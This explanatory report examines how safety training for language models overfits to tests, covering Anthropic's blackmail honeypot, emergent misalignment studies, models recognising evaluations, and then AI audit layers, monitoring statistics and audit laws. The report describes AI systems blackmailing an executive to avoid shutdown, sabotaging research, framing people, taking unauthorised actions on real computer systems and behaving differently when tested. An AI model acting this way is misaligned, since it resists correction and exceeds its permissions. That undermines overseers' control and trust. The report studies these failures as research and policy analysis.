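Developers also train models to behave well, for example not to deceive people or sabotage their work, and use tests to check whether the training worked. Models can overfit to these tests too. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training Claude on cases much like those in one of its safety tests improved Claude's score on that test but not on a broader assessment. By contrast, other researchers have found that training models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made them misbehave in unrelated conversations.

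### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system with the goal of serving American interests reads company emails showing that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe the system and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

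In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and compared several kinds of training that might remove it. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test, which rules out the simplest form of contamination.

Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without software tools. In the honeypots, the model acts on its own, reading and sending emails. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training did not carry over to this setting, so the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude, which fits this account.

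The main alternative explanation is that post-training had accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour. Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly. But that run concentrated on safety data, so it provides little evidence about whether training for other skills contributed.

### Training on cases like the test

The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the honeypots, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

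The team then had the model write new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The new responses also avoided the bait, but they discussed the ethics of the choice at greater length. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
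|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Models trained on the last two datasets did equally well on the honeypots. Anthropic also had an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in this assessment, and that the model trained on advice had the best overall result. They show the size of these differences only in a chart. The assessment is a held-out test, but it is not an independent audit because it is Anthropic's own.

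Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on cases like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

### Why the low score is weak evidence

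Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of all the situations that tempt it, and 1% of those situations resemble the test. Training cuts the rate in that 1% of situations to 1% and changes nothing else. The overall rate is then

$$0.01\times1\%+0.99\times22\%\approx21.8\%$$

The test score has improved 22-fold, while the model's behaviour in use has hardly changed.

Before the training, the test score gave some indication of how the model would behave in other situations that could prompt misbehaviour. Once the model has been trained on cases like those in the test, the score mostly reflects that training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because the developer loses a way of detecting the problem without having fixed much of it.

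Tuning a model to tests can also improve its wider behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked by raising a model's scores on several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour in simulated conversations and on a benchmark the agents had not used, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improving several benchmarks together may make it harder to succeed with tricks that work on only one. But the researchers could tell that the improvement was broad only because they had kept some tests back.

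### Advice, documents and stories

In the advice dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Attackers have been exploiting the delay while defences wait for approval, but an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests keeping human approval for the riskiest actions, and asks whether approval could be faster. The conversation involves no tools, and nobody threatens to shut Claude down.

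The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Most of this text imitated web material such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This experiment used a different starting model and only one kind of honeypot, so the 19% isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

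These gains lasted when the team continued with reinforcement learning. Models that behaved better at the start continued to do better than the others, both on the honeypots and in a light version of the automated assessment.

OpenAI has had less success with a similar method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different documents and models, and OpenAI describes its results as early, but the results still show that a developer can't assume the method will work on its own model.

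### Whether reasons transfer further than responses

A refusal by itself can teach a model many rules. A model trained to refuse to sabotage a rival AI system could learn "do not sabotage rival systems" or "do not get round human oversight to reach a goal". Only the second rules out blackmailing Kyle. The model is more likely to learn the broader rule if the response explains the refusal, which is how Kutasov and colleagues account for their results.

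Two comparisons support this. Adding ethical reasoning to responses that already showed good behaviour lowered the misbehaviour rate from 15% to 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset had the same number of examples. For the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response in a final step to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reasons, however, because the rewritten responses may also have been clearer, more cautious or more consistent. A better control would use responses of the same quality and length with irrelevant reasons. In one variant, the team placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training. This lowered the rate further, perhaps because the model also learned to behave well under pressure.

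The team also chose the best of many datasets by their honeypot scores, so the choice could overfit to the honeypots. The result on the wider assessment therefore matters more than the difference between 3% and 1%.

The experiments also do not show that the model acts on the reasons it gives. The training data contained explanations written for the user, not the model's private reasoning. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This difference remained in Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn a description of good character without fully adopting that character.

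What a model learns from examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same safety examples. The models could end up with different values, which an auditor could not have predicted from the examples alone.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that narrow training can also have unintended effects far beyond the trained task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising violence or saying that AI should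 enslave humans. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

The controls show that this is not just a general effect of fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the change did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. In the educational version, the model still wrote flawed code, but for an innocent reason. This result, from a different team working with a different company's model, fits Anthropic's finding that the reasons for a behaviour affect what a model learns from it.

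Later experiments reproduced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) scored 240 answers from each of two OpenAI models and two Qwen models, and alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, so a developer who removes only the obvious errors from a training set may leave in the more harmful ones.

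Researchers disagree about the cause:

- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Flawed code is what a malicious or careless character would write, so training on it strengthens that character everywhere. The paper identifies internal features linked to such characters, including a "toxic persona", that control the behaviour.
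- *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that the training wears away the model's earlier safety training.
- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a breakdown in the way the model represents characters.

The explanations may overlap, since weaker safety training could allow the model to adopt a bad character. Developers can't yet use any of them to reliably predict how far a new dataset's effects will spread. Thousands of examples of good behaviour in Anthropic's experiments barely changed the model's behaviour outside similar cases, while training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad code changed its answers about politics and power.

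### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

One response to emergent misalignment is to dilute the bad data with good data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by training models on insecure code mixed with helpful and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, the models looked well behaved at every proportion tested. When the researchers added an instruction that set up a coding task, misaligned answers returned and became more frequent as the share of insecure code rose. The pattern held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

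A test in an unfamiliar setting can therefore miss a problem that appears only in settings resembling the bad training data. Someone who used one of these models as a coding assistant would encounter behaviour that ordinary chat tests had not shown.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes this to the model recognising that they were tests. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could plausibly have made the tests easier to recognise. A model may have recognised a test even if its output never mentions one. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated its internal activity into text and found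 cases in which it represented the situation as an evaluation without saying so.

### Choosing tests for an audit

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment is more cautious than the one Anthropic gave in *Teaching Claude Why* in May.

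Anthropic reported in May that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test. In July and August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents don't prove the blackmail score wrong, because hacking differs from blackmail and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, but they show how little of the models' behaviour the test covered.

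An auditor of safety training therefore needs tests that the training team has not trained on or used to choose between methods. Some tests should be very different from the safety training, such as long tasks with tools if the training consisted of chats. Others should resemble the rest of the training data, because conditional misalignment appears on prompts that resemble it. To choose these tests, the auditor has to know what data the developer trained the model on and which tests the developer tracked during development.

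A model's written reasoning can help explain a result, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Auditors will increasingly need access to a model's internal activity as well as its output, and for commercial models, outsiders need the developer's permission to get it.

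## How audits and continuous monitoring work, and what the law requires

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can measure how often a hospital's AI-drafted discharge summaries contain errors by comparing them with the patients' records, without access to the model's weights. Finding out whether a developer trained a model on benchmark questions requires access to the training data, or at least to the model itself.

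### Three layers of audit

Mökander and colleagues divide audits of language models into three layers:

- A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including how it manages quality, how it collected its training data and who is responsible when something fails. The auditor needs internal documents and access to staff.
- A model audit tests the model before anyone builds it into a product. The paper suggests measuring performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness, with the same access to the model and its training data that the developer has.
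- An application audit examines a product built on the model. It checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and suits the model's known limits, then measures its effects on users before and after release. Inputs and outputs are usually enough.

The layers differ in which failures they can detect:

| Layer | Hallucination | Overfitting | Poor generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whether the developer's targets reward guessing | Which tests the developer trained on or tuned the model to | Whether reports of failures in use reach the developer |
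| Model | False statements on general questions | Test questions in the training data, and lower scores on fresh tests | Errors on unusual inputs and unfamiliar problems |
| Application | False or unsupported statements in real outputs | Only indirectly, when results in use fall short of benchmark scores | Errors among the product's actual users and tasks |

A good result at one layer is weak evidence of a good result at the next. TruthfulQA, one of the tests that Mökander and colleagues recommend for model audits, has 817 questions in 38 fields. They warn that a model can do well on it and still be untruthful in a specialised field. A model audit would also have missed the main problem in the Oxford trial, which arose in conversations between chatbots and members of the public.

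The layers therefore have to exchange results. If a model audit finds that a model omits facts from long documents, an application audit can check whether a hospital's product gives the model long documents. The product's error logs then go back to the developer, and a governance audit checks that somebody acts on them.

Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers and use application audits more selectively. For ordinary errors, the cases in courts and clinics suggest that application audits should take priority. The harm in those cases depended on a product's output and whether anyone checked it, and an application audit can measure both without the developer's permission.

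### Monitoring by capability

Because systems change after release, Mökander and colleagues argue that audits must include some continuous monitoring.

Hospitals have traditionally monitored predictive software one task at a time. A model trained to predict sepsis gets worse as patients come to differ from those in its training data, so staff know roughly what to look for. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, point out that a general language model is not trained for any one hospital task and may do dozens of them. They propose grouping tasks by the ability they share, such as summarising or translating, and pooling the errors within each group.

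In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Each task has too few omissions to show a pattern. Pooling the omissions from all three tasks shows that the model leaves out information when its input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input fixes the problem in all three.

Pooling can bring a moderate statistical gain. Suppose staff check 300 outputs a month from each of three tasks, and the share with an omission doubles from 2% to 4% in all three. If each task has its own alarm, set to go off at 13 omissions, there is about an 80% chance that at least one goes off that month. A single alarm set at 27 omissions across all 900 outputs has about a 95% chance of going off, with a similar rate of false alarms. But if the share doubles in only one task, the pooled alarm has about a 30% chance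 of going off, compared with just over 40% for the separate alarms. A hospital should therefore check both the pooled results and the results for each task.

Pooling may help more with finding the cause. In the first scenario, all three separate alarms would sound together only about 7% of the time, so staff would usually investigate one task and could miss what the three had in common. Kellogg and colleagues present a proposal, not a trial, so nobody yet knows how well it works in a hospital.

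### How many outputs to check

Suppose a hospital group checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the group can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For $n$ outputs without an error, the 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that a rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free outputs. One error among the 300 notes would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

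Detecting a change takes many more checks. To compare an earlier error rate $p_1$ with a later one $p_2$, the number of outputs needed from each period is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives a sample size of about 3,800 outputs from each period. At four minutes per output, checking either sample would take one person more than six working weeks. A rise from 2% to 4% needs only about 1,140 outputs from each period, because the difference is twice as large.

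A small monthly sample can therefore miss a serious change. If the group produces 50,000 notes a month, a rise from 2% to 3% adds 500 faulty notes a month. At 300 checks a month, collecting the second sample would take more than a year, and by then the system would have produced over 6,000 extra faulty notes. The group could check more notes, concentrate on the most dangerous errors or accept that it will detect only large changes.

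These calculations assume that staff choose the notes at random, not from complaints or from notes that doctors volunteer.

### Errors that remain after review

If errors occur at rate $p$ and reviewers catch a share $d$ of them, the rate that remains is

$$p(1-d)$$

Suppose 3% of 10,000 outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 240 of the 300 errors and miss 60. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, but reviewers become less careful because they seldom see an error and catch only 40%, they catch 40 of the 100 errors and again miss 60. Patients are no safer, although the drop in logged corrections from 240 to 40 looks like a sixfold improvement.

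A log of corrections records only $p\times d$, so a fall can mean fewer errors or less careful review. Planted errors, which Raka and colleagues suggested for trainees, can help distinguish the two. Staff would have to remove any that reviewers miss before anyone uses the note. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, $d$ is probably between 66% and 90%. If they also correct 2.4% of outputs, about 0.3% to 1.2% of outputs could still contain errors. Planting more errors would narrow the range, but the estimate is valid only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

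### When the measurement has to start again

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor's findings should apply only to the version, users and tasks that the auditor examined. The findings would need a fresh review after an update and would not automatically carry over to another workplace or group of users.

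If a hospital has checked 1,000 notes without finding an error, but the vendor updated the model before the last 100, only those 100 are evidence about the current version. The upper limit on its error rate is therefore about 3%, not 0.3%. The hospital may not know that it should restart its count because, as Kellogg and colleagues note, vendors do not always announce changes to a model's weights.

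New users cause the same problem without any change to the software. If only 15 of 300 clean notes come from patients who speak through an interpreter, the error rate for those patients could be as high as 18%. A monitoring plan should therefore set a minimum sample for each group that is likely to differ. A model that summarises visits well may also make more errors when staff begin to use it for referral letters.

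Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audit findings list the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. They also propose combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with automated checks of fast-changing ones and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

### Using a model as judge

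A language model can check far more outputs than people can. Kellogg and colleagues suggest using one as a judge to screen every output at low cost, with people reviewing the outputs it flags. They add that hospitals must validate the judge separately for each quality it assesses, such as completeness or tone.

Even a fairly good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If a judge flags 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones, and 2% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, it flags 160 of the 200 faulty outputs and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. About three quarters of the flags are mistaken, and the judge misses 40 faulty outputs. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the outputs the judge passed.

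The share of outputs flagged, here 6.5%, is not the error rate. If $r$ is the share flagged, $s$ the share of faulty outputs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, then

$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

This gives the correct 2%, but the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the model starts to write in a new style and the judge's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, the formula with the old value of $f$ gives 3.3%. The hospital would see an apparent rise in errors, although only the judge had become less accurate.

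The judge may also share the blind spots of the model it checks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats independence as having three parts: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor runs on the same model or tools as the system under audit, and whether the evidence can be trusted. If a system's own checks miss a fault with probability $p_A$, the judge misses it with probability $p_B$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then the chance that both miss it is

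$$p_Ap_B+\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second check adds much less protection than it seems to. Using a judge model from another developer may help, but two models trained on much of the same web text can still make the same factual error. Looking up the source gives the judge model evidence that did not come from the first model's memory.

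### Independent auditors at the leading developers

Auditors of the companies that build the most capable models mostly look for misuse, security failures and dangerous behaviour. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" for outside verification of these companies' safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. They propose four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

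- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading companies. The auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and assesses the company as a whole.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

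They consider a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, one of the first level 1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and their assessments were one-off.

Outside evaluators' access has since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work inside the company. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*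 describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

These arrangements let auditors see problems that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

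The developers still set many of the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which at least lets readers judge what conclusions its findings can support.

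The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how narrow an outside review can be. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

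Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments on how much access auditors need. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far these could see into a model, how many queries they could make and how large they were. The value of access depended on the task:

- Estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently depended more on the number of queries and the size of the auditor than on access to the model's internals.
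- Detecting a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another depended mainly on internal access.
- Detecting lies by four language models improved greatly with access to one hidden layer. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not seen in training.

Measuring how often a product hallucinates resembles the first task, because both involve estimating a rate from many outputs. If the comparison holds, an auditor of a medical scribe could do without access to the model's internals by checking more recordings. But the first two experiments used small classifiers built for the purpose, so their results may not apply to commercial products.

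### What each law covers

Most of the new audit laws would not apply if a model invented a court case or put a wrong dose in a medical note. The table compares four laws. It uses "ordinary errors" to mean false or unsupported statements that could harm one user at a time.

| Law | Start | Independent audit | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | Not covered |
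| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Every year | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | For some products | Covered in listed uses |

The three state laws apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

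The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. A chatbot that gave dangerous drug advice to a thousand people in separate conversations would fall outside this definition, even if the advice harmed all of them.

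Some serious incidents fall outside the reporting rules. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because SB 53 limits critical safety incidents to those involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation.

The main addition in Illinois is the audit. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it does. The developer must let the auditor see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read materials on its premises. It must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets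 and security details.

The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue.

The EU AI Act takes a different approach for high-risk systems, a category defined by use. The list includes software for hiring, marking exams, triaging emergency patients and helping judges research the law. AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, also counts as high-risk. Three of the Act's duties bear directly on ordinary errors:

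- Accuracy: the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and keep it throughout its life, and the instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it.
- Human oversight: the design must let people understand the system's limits and override it, and help them stay aware of automation bias.
- Post-market monitoring: the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.

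These duties would require the kind of measurement described above, although the Act sets no maximum error rate. They also have large gaps. Chatbots that answer questions about the news and tools that help scientists write reference lists are not high-risk. The high-risk list includes research tools used by judges but generally not those used by law firms. For most listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, while many medical devices need approval from an outside body. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

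The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the accompanying Code of Practice requires independent outside assessors under specified conditions, but the Code deals with large-scale risks.

Other American measures would increase the supply of auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026, SB 813, which lets organisations qualify as official verifiers but does not require anyone to hire them. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five such organisations. A bill in Congress would require an assessment of large developers every six months, again for catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus and argue that verification should also cover everyday risks where people use AI.

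Even advocates of auditing leave ordinary errors out of its scope. Brundage and colleagues checked their proposed list of risks against 300 recent AI incidents. One of the few incidents they left out involved a machine learning book with invented citations, because it had not caused very significant harm. That is a reasonable choice for a scheme aimed at a few large companies, but it leaves such errors to publishers, courts and professional bodies. The Illinois law does not replace existing duties, so a lawyer who cites an invented case still answers to the court.

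### What happened under earlier audit laws

New York City was the first to make AI audits compulsory. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an annual independent audit for bias, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

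The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or is exempt.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

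The audits that did appear compare how a tool scores or selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. They do not measure whether it picks good candidates, so a tool that chose people at random would tend to pass. A buyer would be wrong to take "audited" to mean "accurate". Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

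Illinois bases its audit requirement on a developer's revenue and the computing power behind its models, which leaves less room than in New York City for argument about who needs an audit. But each developer writes the framework it is audited against, so a company could adopt undemanding rules, follow them and receive a clean report.

It also matters who hires the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already had to commission pollution audits. Normally a factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings taken again. These auditors were 80% less likely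 to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment supports both sides of the argument about auditing. The ordinary audits gave false assurance for years, but better-designed ones were accurate and changed what the factories did. The experiment also suggests a weakness in the Illinois law, since an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still want the contract next year. Pollution is easier to measure than a developer's safety practices, so repeat checks may work less well for AI.

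Publicity can also change companies' behaviour without a legal mandate. Mökander and colleagues cite a study that found commercial software for identifying gender in photographs to be less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. After the study was published, all the companies involved quickly improved their systems. The researchers had tested the products from outside the companies and published the results, whereas an auditor under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to publish.

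### Whether the effort could do more elsewhere

A company can game an audit if it knows what the auditor will test. It can tune its product to the test, as developers have done with benchmarks and safety tests, or send the auditor better outputs than customers receive. Auditors can reduce the first risk by keeping their tests secret and changing them often, and the second by drawing their own sample from outputs that customers have already received. A regulator that relies on outputs supplied by the vendor has neither protection, which was a fault in the Ontario test of medical scribes.

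Cost is a harder objection because checks find fewer errors as models improve. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. Finding each error costs about $310 when 2% of outputs contain one, and about $3,100 when 0.2% do. A hospital might well pay $3,100 to find a missing drug allergy, but nobody would pay it to correct a restaurant's opening hours. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses need no independent audit, and that the same model may need one for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

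Money for reviewing outputs might be better spent on a more accurate model. A new model that cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2% removes 90% of errors, while reviewers who catch 80% of errors would have to read every output to do almost as well. The buyer would still need to measure the error rate in its own setting, because benchmark scores have often been a poor guide. Checking a periodic sample costs far less than reviewing everything, and about 1,500 sampled outputs with no errors would be enough to show that the rate is below 0.2%.

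Another alternative is to train models to abstain when they are uncertain, which can remove false statements without anyone checking them. But a scribe that leaves out every uncertain detail would make few false statements and many omissions. Monitoring has to count both, because a vendor judged on only one would have a reason to reduce it by allowing more of the other.

Formal verification can do better than any audit where it applies. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, so the result covers every input the specification allows instead of a sample. The specification has to be exact, such as a rule that a program must never read outside its own memory. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for a note that records everything important a patient said, so a person still has to compare the note with the visit to find omissions.

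Looking up every citation in a legal filing is a simpler exhaustive check, and it would let reviewers focus on whether each case supports the argument.
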